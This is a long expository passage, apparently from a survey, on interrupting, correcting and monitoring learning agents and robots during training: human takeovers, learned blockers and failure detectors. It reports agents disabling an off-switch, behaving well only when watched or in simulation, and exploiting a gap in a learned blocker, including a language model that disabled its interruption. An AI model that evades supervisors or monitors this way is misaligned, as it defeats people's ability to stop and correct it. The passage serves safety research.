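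Such a penalty gives the agent as much reason to keep the supervisor from pressing the button as to move safely. A wheeled robot might learn to drive behind a cabinet, where the supervisor can't see it. The reward alone doesn't distinguish between these two solutions, so the designer has to prevent the agent from influencing the button or the supervisor's view of the robot.

Human judgement can also supply the missing information. In *Parenting* (2019), a person compares short clips of the agent's behaviour. The paper argues that this makes the agent safely interruptible in a similar grid, because the person would never prefer a clip in which the agent avoids an interruption. This works only if the person notices the avoidance.

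Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting interrupted episodes is likely to introduce its own bias. The "undo" function on the self-driving Twizy discarded episodes in which someone else needed the road, so the agent learned mostly from driving on an empty road.

### Agents that can take the supervisor into account

The agents above learn about interruptions only through their effect on reward. An agent that could predict when a supervisor will intervene would have more ways to avoid the intervention.

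Some of this behaviour appears even without such a model. Langlois and Everitt built a task in which a supervisor first simulates the agent's policy, then blocks the agent in reality if the policy exploited a flaw in the reward during the simulation. Q-learning exploited the flaw in both settings, so the supervisor caught it every time. In all 100 training runs, an evolution strategy behaved well in simulation and exploited the flaw in reality. It had no model of the supervisor and had only kept the variations that scored well. Although Q-learning received less reward, Langlois and Everitt consider it arguably preferable because the supervisor can see from its failure that the reward is flawed.

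An agent that is indifferent to the off switch may also still misbehave when nobody is watching. In another of the 2017 grids, a supervisor was present half the time and punished the agent for taking a forbidden shortcut. Both A2C and Rainbow learned to take the shortcut only when the supervisor was absent.

Language models can work out what a button does from a description, without training on the task. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the layout and mechanics of the off-switch grid but did not mention safety. Without safety feedback, the model took the detour to the button and disabled the interruption. When it received a bare warning each time it stepped on the button, it wrote a rule to avoid the button and took the direct route. Gemini 3 Flash pressed the button less often even without warnings.

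However, a model that leaves the button alone does not necessarily accept interruption. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026), one version of the Qwen3 model scored close to the maximum for safe behaviour, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an object to collect. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a method for testing how language-model agents respond to shutdown requests, likewise does not treat its annotations as evidence of a model's motives.

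Orseau and Armstrong prove only a limited result for agents that build detailed models of their surroundings. They show that an idealised agent, which can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, can be safely interruptible in a weaker sense, meaning that its average loss approaches zero over time. No computer could run this agent. The proof also treats interruptions as changes to the agent's own policy, not as part of the environment it models.

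Yudkowsky's *Interruptibility* (2017) treats the problem as part of corrigibility, the broader aim of building an advanced agent that lets its creators correct their mistakes. Even in this narrower problem, indifference to interruption is not always the right goal. A robot that knows it will be switched off at two every morning shouldn't resist, but should put down what it is carrying beforehand. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that such scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

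## Taking the controls instead of stopping

Many robot-learning systems published since 2024 give the supervisor a hand controller, so that they can take over and show the agent a way out of trouble instead of only stopping it.

The main benefit of taking the controls is faster learning. Most of these systems teach robot arms tasks such as plugging in a USB stick, where the agent earns 1 point if the plug goes in and nothing otherwise. An agent that never gets the plug in receives only zeros and has almost nothing to learn from. Stopping the robot doesn't help, because a stopped attempt also earns zero. But a supervisor who takes the controls can finish the insertion, which adds a reward to the agent's memory.

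Human takeovers made a large difference in some of the comparisons in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*. With 20 demonstrations but no takeovers, a robot arm failed all 50 test attempts at inserting a plug after 8 minutes of training, and all 50 at pulling open a drawer after 45 minutes. With takeovers and the same training times, it succeeded in all 50 attempts at each task.

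### How HIL-SERL learns from takeovers

The system with takeovers in that comparison was HIL-SERL, which Luo, Xu, Wu and Levine published in 2025. Training starts with about 20 demonstrations. The supervisor moves the arm's gripper by pushing, pulling or twisting a knob called a SpaceMouse, and the software stores these steps in a demonstration memory.

The agent then attempts the task by itself. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up modelled on HIL-SERL. The agent receives camera images and the gripper's position, and picks a small displacement of the gripper at each step. The software cuts off any movement that would leave a fixed box around the task. Whenever the supervisor moves the SpaceMouse, its commands replace the agent's, and when the supervisor lets go, the agent resumes. After each episode, the supervisor puts the objects back by hand.

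The software stores every step in an online memory and also copies the steps from takeovers, called corrections, into the demonstration memory. For each update, the agent draws half its examples from each memory, a rule that *HiL-ResRL* (Liu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) adopted for a related system. Corrections get extra weight because they are in both memories. Suppose the online memory holds 20,000 steps and the demonstration memory 7,000, of which 5,000 are corrections. The agent then draws each correction almost four times as often as one of its own steps. The agent can learn from the supervisor's actions because its learning method is off-policy.

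Other research groups have since run HIL-SERL on their own robots. In *One Demonstration Is Enough*, it learned to insert a USB stick in 6 minutes. It needed 8 minutes for a plug, 45 for a drawer, and between 48 and 70 to hang a clothes hanger, a correction tape and a spoon on a hook. It then succeeded in all 50 attempts at each task, although the objects always started in the same place.

HIL-SERL succeeded less often in harder tests. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested it on five tasks, including inserting a computer memory module and folding a towel. It succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts on average, and the supervisor was in control for 34.3 per cent of the training steps. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reported 83.7 per cent success on a partly different set of tasks, with the supervisor in control for 54 per cent of training.

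### Mobile robots trained in 15 minutes

Takeovers also work on mobile robots. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot with a method called PVP4Real. Five times a second, the agent chose a forward speed and a turning rate, and the robot's own controller moved the legs or wheels. A supervisor with a joystick could take over at any time.

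The agent received no reward for the task. During a takeover, it instead adjusted its value estimate to reduce this error:

(Q(s, a_human) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_agent) + 1)²

The estimate for the supervisor's action moves towards 1, and that for the action it replaced moves towards −1. On all steps, the estimate also moves towards γQ(s′, a′), which spreads these values to earlier states. Another term pulls the policy towards the supervisor's actions. The agent thus learns from both the supervisor's actions and the ones the supervisor rejected, whereas RLIF uses only the rejection.

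Training took 2,000 steps, or just under seven minutes of supervision, and less than 15 minutes in total. In one task, the delivery robot had to drive along a corridor 2.5 metres wide while people walked across its path, including during training. In three tests of 20 trials each, it got past fixed obstacles 85 per cent of the time, got past a walking person 90 per cent of the time, and always stopped for a person who suddenly stepped in front of it. An agent that only imitated a similar amount of human driving succeeded 50, 45 and 60 per cent of the time in the same tests.

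Even with 20 successful stops out of 20, the true failure rate could be as high as 14 per cent. The 90 per cent figure is also hard to interpret as a measure of safety, because it counts a trial as a failure whether the robot hit something or got stuck. Peng and colleagues report crashes separately only for a simulated driving task. They do not say how often the real robot hit anything during training, when people were walking in front of an agent that had just begun to learn.

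### How people actually steer

PVP4Real treats the supervisor's actions as optimal. Teegavarapu and colleagues examined how good such actions are. Eight people with experience of remote-controlling robots each supervised HIL-SERL training of a simulated robot on three tasks, for a total of 24 runs and about 200,000 steps. They watched the robot on a screen from two camera angles and steered it with a SpaceMouse.

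To judge the takeovers, the researchers trained a separate agent to master each task and used its value function, V*, to measure progress. Judged one action at a time, the robot was doing about as well when people took over as when they didn't. The difference lay in its recent progress:

V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k})

Before a takeover, this difference was usually close to zero or negative, because the value had levelled off or fallen. People took over when the robot had made no progress for a while, rather than in response to a single bad action.

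Participants steered only moderately well when they took over. Their action had a higher value than the robot's in 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections, depending on the participant, while choosing at random between the two would give about 50 per cent. On average, an action during a takeover implied a route to the goal 3.2 times as long as the best one, compared with 1.9 times for a demonstration. In 30 per cent of takeovers, the robot ended up further from completing the task. One likely reason is that a takeover starts wherever the robot got into trouble, while a demonstration starts from a convenient position.

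The study provides little evidence about how people react to danger. Nothing in the simulation could break, and the participants' role was to step in when they thought the robot was failing or progressing too slowly. V* also measures only progress towards the goal, so if a participant had backed the arm away from a shelf it was about to hit, the analysis could have counted this as a poor correction.

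Because corrections are imperfect, Teegavarapu and colleagues use them mainly to suggest where the agent should explore. Their method, Q-OIL, adds a bonus b to every step of a takeover. This could have taught the agent to get into trouble, much as the arm in an earlier example learned to provoke stops. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a bonus of 0.5, a takeover lasting 20 steps would be worth about 9 points, while completing the task earns only 1. Q-OIL therefore keeps two value estimates:

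Task estimate: target = r + γQ_task(s′, a′)

Optimistic estimate: target = r + b + γQ_task(s′, a′)

The policy follows the optimistic estimate, but the targets for both estimates take the value of the next step from the task estimate, which contains no bonus. The bonus therefore makes the supervisor's actions more attractive without raising the value of the states that led to the takeover. In simulation, a version with a single estimate performed worse as the bonus grew. On a real robot arm, Q-OIL achieved success rates 10 to 50 percentage points higher than other methods, with about 30 per cent less human effort.

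### What an intervention count measures

Researchers often report how much a person had to intervene, but a lower figure does not necessarily mean a safer robot, because people also take over when the robot is merely stuck. Deng and colleagues consider this the main source of human effort in such training. Suppose a supervisor takes over 95 times because the robot is stuck and 5 times because it is about to hit something. A change that halves the number of stalls reduces the total by almost half, but the robot is still just as likely to hit something. The count also falls if the supervisor stops paying attention and misses dangers.

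How much a method appears to reduce human intervention also depends on the measure. When a two-armed robot learned to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, Q-OIL needed 17 takeovers and a rival method 36. The share of steps under human control differed much less, at 18.1 per cent with Q-OIL and 25.2 per cent with the rival method.

Results for the same method can also vary greatly between experiments. The two UniIntervene papers come from overlapping teams, who used the same model of arm and the same kind of hand controller. Both tested HIL-SERL on three tasks with the same or similar names:

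| Task | Success, Deng and colleagues | Human control | Success, Lin and colleagues | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a tube | 60% | 30.2% | 85% | 39.7% |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 85% | 30.5% | 85% | 63.1% |
| Folding a towel | 85% | 49.8% | 75% | 76.6% |

On the whiteboard task, human control doubled while the success rate stayed the same. The papers don't explain the difference, which could come from the task or from an operator who was quicker to step in. Intervention rates are therefore most useful for comparing methods within one experiment, and even there they mainly measure the supervisor's workload.

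### Letting software do the steering

Since most takeovers deal with stalls, a program can handle many of them. UniIntervene, the system built by Deng and colleagues, uses a neural network to estimate the value V of the current situation, from 0 at the start of the task to 1 at completion. It then calculates a risk score from the last K steps:

R = (1 − V_t) × Σ γ_rⁱ(ε − ΔV_{t−i}), summed from i = 0 to K − 1

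ΔV is the change in value at each step, ε is the expected progress per step, and γ_r gives older steps less weight. The agent keeps control until the score passes a threshold. The program then searches its memory for a similar failure, picks a good state that the robot reached later in that episode, and steers the robot towards it.

With UniIntervene, people controlled the robot for 14.6 per cent of steps, compared with 34.3 per cent under HIL-SERL, and average success rose from 81 to 88 per cent. But its risk score measures lack of progress and doesn't directly measure danger, so an arm that moves quickly towards its goal past someone's hand gets a low score. The factor 1 − V_t also makes the program less sensitive near the end of a task. A stall at a value of 0.9 counts for a seventh as much as the same stall at 0.3, although a half-inserted memory module may be easy to break. The program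 learns its values from recorded episodes in which every successful attempt receives rising progress labels, even if the arm scraped the table. Deng and colleagues still want a person present for rare or unsafe failures.

Its successor, UniIntervene++, learns to choose between three controllers: the agent's own policy, a program that guides the arm back towards a successful demonstration, and a scripted program that plans movements from the estimated positions of the objects. It applies a small penalty for using help and regularly lets the agent work unassisted to measure its improvement. As the robot learned to transfer a ring, the agent's share of control rose from 36 to 91 per cent and its success rate from zero to 88 per cent.

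Across five tasks, a person controlled the robot for only 0.77 per cent of the steps, and average success was 89.7 per cent. Programs did most of the steering. Together with people, they controlled 56 per cent of the steps, so the agent had not quickly become independent. Lin and colleagues kept human takeover as a safety backstop, and people used it mainly early in training, when the agent could enter unsafe states.

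This arrangement makes it hard for the supervisor to stay alert. The ring task took 131 minutes of training, and a person steered for 0.3 per cent of the steps, or about 24 seconds.

*One Demonstration Is Enough* presents AutoSERL, a system meant to make human takeovers unnecessary. It compares the gripper's position with a moving section of a single recorded demonstration. If the gripper strays more than 2 centimetres from that section, the software guides it back, unless that would return it to an earlier part of the path. If the gripper makes almost no progress for 20 steps near the target object, the software moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration.

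On five of six tasks, AutoSERL learned at least as fast as HIL-SERL. The agent could also improve on the demonstration it learned from. One demonstration took 99 steps to insert a plug, and the trained agent needed 54. With AutoSERL's discount factor of 0.97, finishing 45 steps sooner makes the final reward worth about four times as much at the start.

Someone still has to mark which attempts succeed. AutoSERL did less well in the tests by Lin and colleagues, where it needed human control for 14.3 per cent of the steps. When the gripper closed without catching the ring, AutoSERL led it back to the recorded path but did not reopen it, so the arm carried on without the ring.

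Automatic steering can lead the robot toward failure. When the researchers switched off AutoSERL's recovery step but kept the guidance, the agent learned less well than with no interventions, because the guidance sometimes took it close to failure and left it there. The recorded path avoids obstacles that were present during the demonstration, but it does not protect a person who later reaches across it.

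### Keeping a stop beside the takeover

HiL-ResRL, the system built by Liu and colleagues, gives the supervisor both options. It starts from a policy that has learned a task by imitation and no longer changes. The agent learns only a correction to it:

action = a_base + λa_correction

The factor λ, between 0 and 1, limits the size of the correction. During a takeover, the supervisor's command replaces the agent's correction, but the base policy stays active. If λ were 0.5 and the supervisor and base policy had the same maximum command, the supervisor could cancel only half of the base policy's full-speed movement in the wrong direction.

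The supervisor can trigger an emergency reset when steering can't resolve a danger or deadlock. The reset marks the attempt as a failure and starts a routine that returns the robot to a safe position. The agent has no reason to provoke resets, because it earns 1 point for success and nothing otherwise. However, the reset depends on the training software, so it can't replace a stop button that works independently of it.

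Liu and colleagues also counted how often the robot stopped automatically because it reached a joint limit or met too much force, events that are close to near misses. In one hour of learning to push a multi-pin plug into its socket, the robot stopped 15 times without a supervisor and twice with one. The difference is large, but each condition had only one hour of training. The supervisor could both steer the robot and trigger resets, so it's unclear which of the two prevented the stops.

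The other papers measure safety even less directly. Those on Q-OIL, PVP4Real, UniIntervene, UniIntervene++ and AutoSERL report success rates and various measures of training time or human effort, but none counts damage or near misses during training on the real robot. They give good evidence that takeovers speed up learning, but the evidence that takeovers prevent accidents is mainly those 15 stops against two.

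### The hazards of changing hands

A takeover can also cause harm, particularly at the moment control passes to the person. If the person steers by moving their own arm, that arm will rarely be in the same position as the robot's. If the robot immediately copied the person's posture, its target angles would jump suddenly. On the Open Ant, a gap of 13 degrees was enough to command full torque from a motor.

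*ROVE* (2026) describes a procedure for avoiding such jumps on a humanoid robot with dexterous hands. When a supervisor sees a failure coming, they pause the agent's commands. A second person, wearing a virtual-reality headset and motion-capture equipment, then matches the robot's posture as closely as possible. The supervisor then switches control to that person, while a filter smooths out the remaining difference.

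Smoothing delays the robot's response. A simple filter might close a tenth of the remaining gap at each step. A difference of 30 degrees then causes a first movement of only 3 degrees, but at 20 steps a second the robot is still almost 4 degrees off after one second. It would also slow an evasive movement. If the robot is losing its balance, it may fall during the pause, before the second person has finished matching its posture.

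Even skilled operators moved hesitantly after taking over, pulling the robot's hand back or spending time getting used to its posture. A robot trained to imitate all of these movements became hesitant too, and did worse than one trained only on demonstrations. *ROVE* therefore places a large penalty at the end of this period of adjustment and trains the robot to favour the movements that lead to recovery. Over three rounds of training, the robot's success rate rose from 45 to 80 per cent at wiping a whiteboard and from 57 to 87 per cent at putting bread into a toaster.

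Simpler controllers such as a SpaceMouse avoid part of the problem. A SpaceMouse sends displacements from the gripper's current position, so the supervisor doesn't have to match the robot's posture, although the robot may still reverse direction abruptly. For their two-armed robot, Teegavarapu and colleagues used a second pair of arms that copied the robot's movements while the agent was in control. These arms were already in the right position whenever the supervisor grasped them. But they also copy the agent's sudden movements within arm's length of the supervisor, who therefore needs protection from them as well as from the robot.

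Returning control to the agent is also risky. When the supervisor lets go of a SpaceMouse, the agent's next command takes effect at once and may undo the correction if the policy has not yet learned from it. The robot may also be in a position that the agent has never experienced. In the drone simulations by Conrad and colleagues, the risk of collision rose after control returned to the agent. A supervisor should therefore have the robot moving slowly and clear of obstacles before letting go, and keep watching for the next few seconds with a hand near the stop button.

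## Training a program to stop the agent in the supervisor's place

Whether people stop a robot or steer it, someone has to watch it throughout training, and people watch less carefully as the robot improves. A program does not have this problem. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues trained a program to take over a supervisor's blocking decisions after about four hours. They tested it on Atari video games rather than on robots. Nothing in these games can do real harm, so the researchers chose certain outcomes to count as catastrophes.

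### Four hours of human blocking

A new agent starts to play a game that has been slowed down so that a person can keep up. At each step, the person sees the screen and the action the agent proposes. If the action would cause a catastrophe, the person blocks it, and the agent receives a penalty in place of its reward. Two of the researchers did this for about four and a half hours per game. The software stored every screen and proposed action, labeled by whether the person had blocked the action.

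The researchers then paused the game and used the labels to train a classifier, the blocker. This is a neural network that takes the screen image and the proposed action and gives a score p(s, a) between 0 and 1, which is higher the more the situation resembles those in which the person intervened. The blocker applies a simple rule:

block action a in state s if p(s, a) > c

The threshold c determines which errors the blocker makes. Missing a catastrophe is much worse than blocking a harmless action, so the researchers set c low enough to miss as few catastrophes as possible. They suggest starting with a very low c, which blocks many harmless actions, and raising it until the agent can learn the task.

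Finally, the blocker replaced the person, and the game ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours. The blocker no longer changes at this stage, and it keeps supervising the agent however well the agent plays. Unlike the stops that Ainsworth and colleagues derived from an expert's runs, the blocker learned from a person's judgments of actions the agent proposed, including bad ones that no expert would take.

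### What the blocker prevented

In Pong, a table-tennis game, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, which does no harm in the normal game. In Space Invaders, it was shooting the player's own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, it was losing a life on the first level.

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the scheme in place, agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but was still far from zero. A robot like the A1 receives 20 commands a second, so the same rates per command would mean a catastrophe every 10 seconds without the blocker and every 8 minutes with it.

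The Pong blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained with. Saunders and colleagues tested it on agents with different networks, one with a different learning method, and one that had previously earned points for entering the forbidden zone. It stopped every attempt to enter, even by the agent that sought out the zone. But the zone is a fixed strip of the screen, which makes the danger very easy to recognise.

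### An agent that found a gap

Learning agents are known to exploit a flaw in Road Runner. If the bird dies at the right moment, it repeats part of the first level, where an unskilled player scores more points than on the second, so dying can raise the agent's score.

An early version of the blocker kept deaths rare for most of the first 16 million frames. Then the death rate rose almost to the level of an agent without oversight. In the videos, the bird ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. This position looked different from the others, and the blocker apparently did not recognise the danger.

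The agent could find this gap without knowing that a blocker existed. It received a penalty whenever it tried to die in a way the blocker recognised and earned extra points when it happened on a way the blocker missed, so learning made the missed behaviour more frequent. Saunders and colleagues describe this as a random search for adversarial examples, which are inputs that a classifier gets wrong. The search lasted 16 million frames, 800 times the 20,000 labelled frames from which the blocker had learned.

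To repair the blocker, the researchers looked through the 20,000 frames for wrong labels, spent 20 minutes correcting them and retrained it. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. But they only knew that the blocker needed repair because the agent had already died many times, and on a real robot those deaths would have been accidents.

Testing the blocker on labelled examples it has not seen may not reveal such gaps. In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) trained blockers for a simulated grid where an agent must reach a goal without stepping into water. Blockers trained on 1,000 labelled steps caught between 96 and 100 per cent of the dangerous actions in such a test. But a standard agent guarded by a blocker trained on that much data still ended up in the water 157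 times during its own training, compared with 188 times without a blocker. Prakash and colleagues point out that it is hard to train a blocker for states the agent has not yet encountered.

The blocker helped more when the researchers paired it with an agent that first learned to predict the results of its actions and then used those predictions to plan. That agent entered the water 100 times without a blocker and 22 times with one. They think the agent's early exploration gave the blocker a better range of examples, and the agent also learned to avoid the water sooner, so the blocker's errors mattered less.

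### Why punishment alone failed

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether the blocking was necessary. A person again blocked all catastrophes at first, but afterwards the agent only received penalties for them and nothing stopped it. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the total reward the agent could get in an episode, so it could never gain by causing a catastrophe. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but the rate did not fall to zero in any of the games.

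The 2018 conference version of *Trial without Error* explains that in Pong, the agent kept trying catastrophic actions because it forgot what it had learned about them. Once the agent has learned to avoid the forbidden zone, its new data contain no more visits to it. Training on these data changes the same network parameters that hold what it learned about the zone, so it gradually forgets to avoid it. Eventually the agent tries a catastrophic action again, receives the penalty and relearns to avoid the zone. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3.

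To check this explanation, the researchers counted how often a guarded Pong agent attempted a catastrophe that the blocker then prevented. They varied whether the agent went on learning, by setting the learning rate to its usual value or to zero. They also varied whether it drew its actions at random from the policy's probabilities or always took the most probable one:

| How the agent chose actions | Learning rate | Attempts per episode | Standard error |
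|---|---|---|---|
| At random, by probability | 0.0001 | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Always the most probable | 0.0001 | 0.079 | 0.017 |
| At random, by probability | 0 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Always the most probable | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The results are strong evidence that continued learning was causing the relapses. Switching off learning cut the rate of attempts to a quarter when the agent made random choices and to zero when it did not. Removing random choices while the agent was still learning raised the rate to about one attempt in 13 episodes, though it should have lowered the rate if those choices were the main cause.

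A robot that is still in training or whose parts are wearing out has to keep learning, so switching off learning can't be the way to prevent forgetting. An off-policy agent like the A1's can replay old penalties from its memory, which should slow the forgetting until newer steps replace those penalties. The blocker has to stay in place even after the agent seems to have learned the danger, because a blocker that no longer changes can't forget in this way.

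### Safer agents make labels more expensive

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed to train a blocker with this formula:

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe once in 166 observations, and the blocker needed 120 examples of catastrophes. Multiplying these gives about 15,900 seconds, or 4.4 hours, of the person's time.

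The middle number, observations per catastrophe, is small only because the agent was untrained and kept heading for the forbidden zone. After 200,000 frames it had mostly learned to stay away, and only about one observation in 100,000 was a catastrophe. If the agent had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds. That is about 110 days of labelling around the clock, or more than 330 eight-hour working days, even though the program only has to recognise a strip at the bottom of a screen.

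The safer the agent, then, the longer a person must supervise it to train its blocker. This is a problem for robotics, where engineers often start with a policy trained in simulation or on human demonstrations. Such a policy makes dangerous mistakes too rarely for a person to collect many examples.

The researchers had this problem in Space Invaders. After a person blocked the agent from shooting the left-hand barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier and never provided examples for the other two barriers. They estimated that waiting for these examples would take 70 hours, so they started some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right. An engineer could similarly start a robot arm close to a shelf at low speed, or collect dangerous examples in a simulator.

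Exposing the agent to danger earlier reduces the work of collecting labels but relies more on the supervisor. If the supervisor catches 95 per cent of dangerous actions, about 6 of the 120 examples will be real accidents. The paper also suggests calling the supervisor only when the agent approaches danger or an unfamiliar place, but the program that decides when to call must then catch every such case.

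When the scheme works, it can save a lot of labour. In Space Invaders, labelling about 40,000 frames took four hours, while Saunders and colleagues estimate that supervising all 5 million frames of training would have taken 125 hours. At the labelling speed, 5 million frames would take 500 hours. Their estimate may be lower because the agent chose an action only on every fourth frame. The saving disappears in games where dangers are rarer. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges it could fall from, and a person would need at least a year to watch them.

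### From games to robots

In the Atari experiments, the researchers could slow the game down, which was the most obvious of several advantages that a robot's supervisor would lack. A person who takes 0.8 seconds per decision would need the A1 to run at a sixteenth of its normal speed. An arm can often move that slowly, but a trotting robot would fall over between steps.

On a fast robot, the labels therefore have to come from stops or takeovers in real time, which happen after the mistake. If the software labels only the last command before the intervention as dangerous, the blocker learns to recognise the aftermath of a mistake. The software has to label earlier commands as well, without knowing exactly which one caused the danger.

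Saunders and colleagues also chose only catastrophes that the agent could still avoid at the last moment, which they call "locally avoidable". In Pong, the agent only has to move the paddle up. Losing a point is different, because the decisive mistake may have happened hundreds of frames earlier. Many dangers on a robot also can't be avoided at the last moment. If an arm is moving towards a shelf, the blocker has to intervene while there is still room to brake. When a robot is losing its balance, there may be no action left that prevents the fall.

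When the program blocks an action, the robot needs another one to take. None of the Atari blockers had to learn which one. In Pong, the substitute was always "up". In Space Invaders, it was the agent's own action without the shot. In Road Runner, the agent had to choose again, and the software never blocked the action with the lowest danger score, so at least one always remained. A robot has no action that is safe everywhere. Standing still works for the A1 on its mats, but an arm that stops while tipping a jug will keep pouring.

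Safety can depend on what the robot does instead of the rejected movements, as a simulated experiment shows. In *WAtcher* (2026), a learned guard checks each short sequence of movements that a robot plans. If the guard rejects the sequence, the robot retreats and plans again. Over 80 trials, the guard reduced the share with a hazard from 21.3 to 6.3 per cent. With a perfect detector, which rejected exactly the hazardous sequences, 2.5 per cent of trials still had a hazard. That is only two trials, but their hazards were not caused by a failure to recognise danger.

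*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a program that also learned which action to substitute, and tests it on a real arm. The program had to keep the arm from spilling an open bag of sweets it was holding. It estimated from camera images whether a spill was still avoidable, and when this estimate fell below a threshold, a learned safety policy replaced the command to the arm. The program overrode a human operator who tried to pull the bag up sharply by its closed end, but only slowed the movement when the operator moved the bag from side to side.

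### Miss rates on real robots

Recent hardware tests mostly use robots that have finished training, and they usually measure task failures, only some of which would be dangerous. They still give an idea of how many failures a learned monitor misses.

In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) monitored a robot arm by looking for signs of failure inside the neural network that controlled it. The arm had to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot. The best version of the monitor caught 8 of 11 failures, typically about two seconds before the operator stopped the arm, and raised one false alarm in 8 successful attempts. It missed 27 per cent of failures, but with so few failures the true rate could be between about 6 and 61 per cent. When the arm had to stack two cups inside a third, the monitor caught every failure with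 the second cup and none with the first.

The researchers attribute these misses to the human stop. The operator protected the robot by halting the arm about two seconds after something went wrong, but this left few examples of failure for training the program. Only 9 to 14 per cent of the recorded images in a failed attempt showed the failure, compared with about 65 per cent in one of the researchers' simulations, where nobody intervened.

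One way around this is to learn only from successes. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, look for two warning signs: camera images unlike those in successful attempts, and a policy that proposes widely scattered actions for the same situation. They tested the method on three simulated tasks and two real ones, in which an arm folded a rope into a pretzel shape and a mobile robot pushed a chair. The program can raise the alarm when both signs appear or when either does, and its thresholds can be higher or lower. Averaged over the five tasks, the choice had these effects:

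| Alarm rule | Failures missed | Successes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Both signs, higher thresholds | 28% | 16% |
| Both signs, lower thresholds | 9% | 35% |
| Either sign, higher thresholds | 2% | 82% |
| Either sign, lower thresholds | under 1% | 95% |

A program that stops the robot in 95 per cent of the attempts that would have succeeded misses almost no failures, but the robot hardly ever finishes its task. Römer and colleagues prefer the second rule for general use and suggest the "either" rules where failures could endanger people. They also prove a limit on false alarms in familiar conditions. A supervisor who wants to rule out catastrophes would need a similar limit on missed failures, but Römer and colleagues have none, because proving one would require examples of failures.

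A problem like the one in Road Runner has also occurred on a real robot. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), a robot arm pulled blocks from a Jenga tower while a learned program replaced commands that could topple it. A version that did not account for its own uncertainty classified unfamiliar actions as safe, and the tower fell. A version that counted high uncertainty as a danger had fewer failures when the researchers replayed 50 recorded sequences that had brought the tower down. Treating unfamiliar actions as dangerous prevents some failures, but exploration consists largely of such actions, so the same rule could also keep an agent from learning.

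A few systems predict trouble while the robot is still learning. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, trained a robot hand with 16 joints. An operator pressed a pedal to take over, and a network learned from these presses to predict the next takeover. The program doesn't block anything. It adds a second goal to the policy's usual one of choosing actions with a high estimated value:

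J = r̂ − d̂ − 0.4p̂ − u

Here r̂ is the predicted reward, d̂ the predicted probability that the episode ends, p̂ the predicted probability that the operator takes over at the next step, and u the disagreement among five predictions of what will happen. The policy therefore avoids situations where the operator would probably take over or that the network can't predict well. Yin and colleagues keep p̂ out of the reward and the value estimates so that the operator's habits don't change what counts as success.

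At the end of training on a drawer-opening task, the operator controlled 1.8 per cent of the steps with the predictive network and 11.3 per cent without it. After training, the hand opened the drawer in 19 of 20 attempts with the network, compared with 15 without it. These results come from one training run per task with one operator, and the network might need recalibrating for a more cautious operator. They also measure only effort and success, not how many dangers the network would have missed on its own. A policy that tries to lower a predicted risk can also drift to places where the prediction is wrong, as the Road Runner agent did. But here the operator is still watching, and each further takeover corrects the network.

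*Failure-Aware RL* (2026) hands control to a recovery policy when a learned critic predicts a failure that would require human intervention. In Deng and colleagues' tests of UniIntervene, this method needed human control for 24.6 per cent of steps, compared with 34.3 per cent for HIL-SERL, but its average success rate was 77 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for HIL-SERL. It fell furthest behind HIL-SERL on inserting a memory module, where a near miss looks almost the same as a correct fit.

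UniIntervene's trigger reached an F1 score of 0.882 on recorded data. This score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of relevant moments caught, so the miss rate could be anywhere from zero to 21 per cent. Since the trigger is designed to detect stalls, even a low miss rate would not show that it can detect danger.

In the earlier example with 400 dangerous events, a supervisor could miss no more than about one in 40,000. The two monitors above with measured miss rates miss far more, between one failure in 11 and one in 4, at settings that leave the robot usable. Such a program could still be useful alongside an attentive person. If the supervisor misses 20 of the 400 events and the program misses 9 per cent of those, only about two get through. As with two human supervisors, the gain is smaller if both miss the same things, such as a danger that barely shows on camera.

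## Automatic protections and what they leave to the human

A learned monitor detects only dangers that resemble the examples it was trained on. Engineers can also set limits in advance, such as a maximum tilt or a minimum distance from a person, and have software or hardware enforce them. Some of these protections restrict every command the agent sends, while others act only when the robot is already falling.

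### Limits on every command

A limit on torque, speed or position works from the agent's first random action. Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, used such limits to train a Minitaur, a four-legged robot of about 7 kilograms, without a simulator. They made the motors respond weakly to position errors and passed the agent's commands through a filter that weakens rapid changes. The filter reduces a tremor that repeats ten times a second by more than half but leaves a slow swing of the leg almost unchanged. The power limit on the D'Kitty and the current check on the Atari machine protect motors in a similar way.

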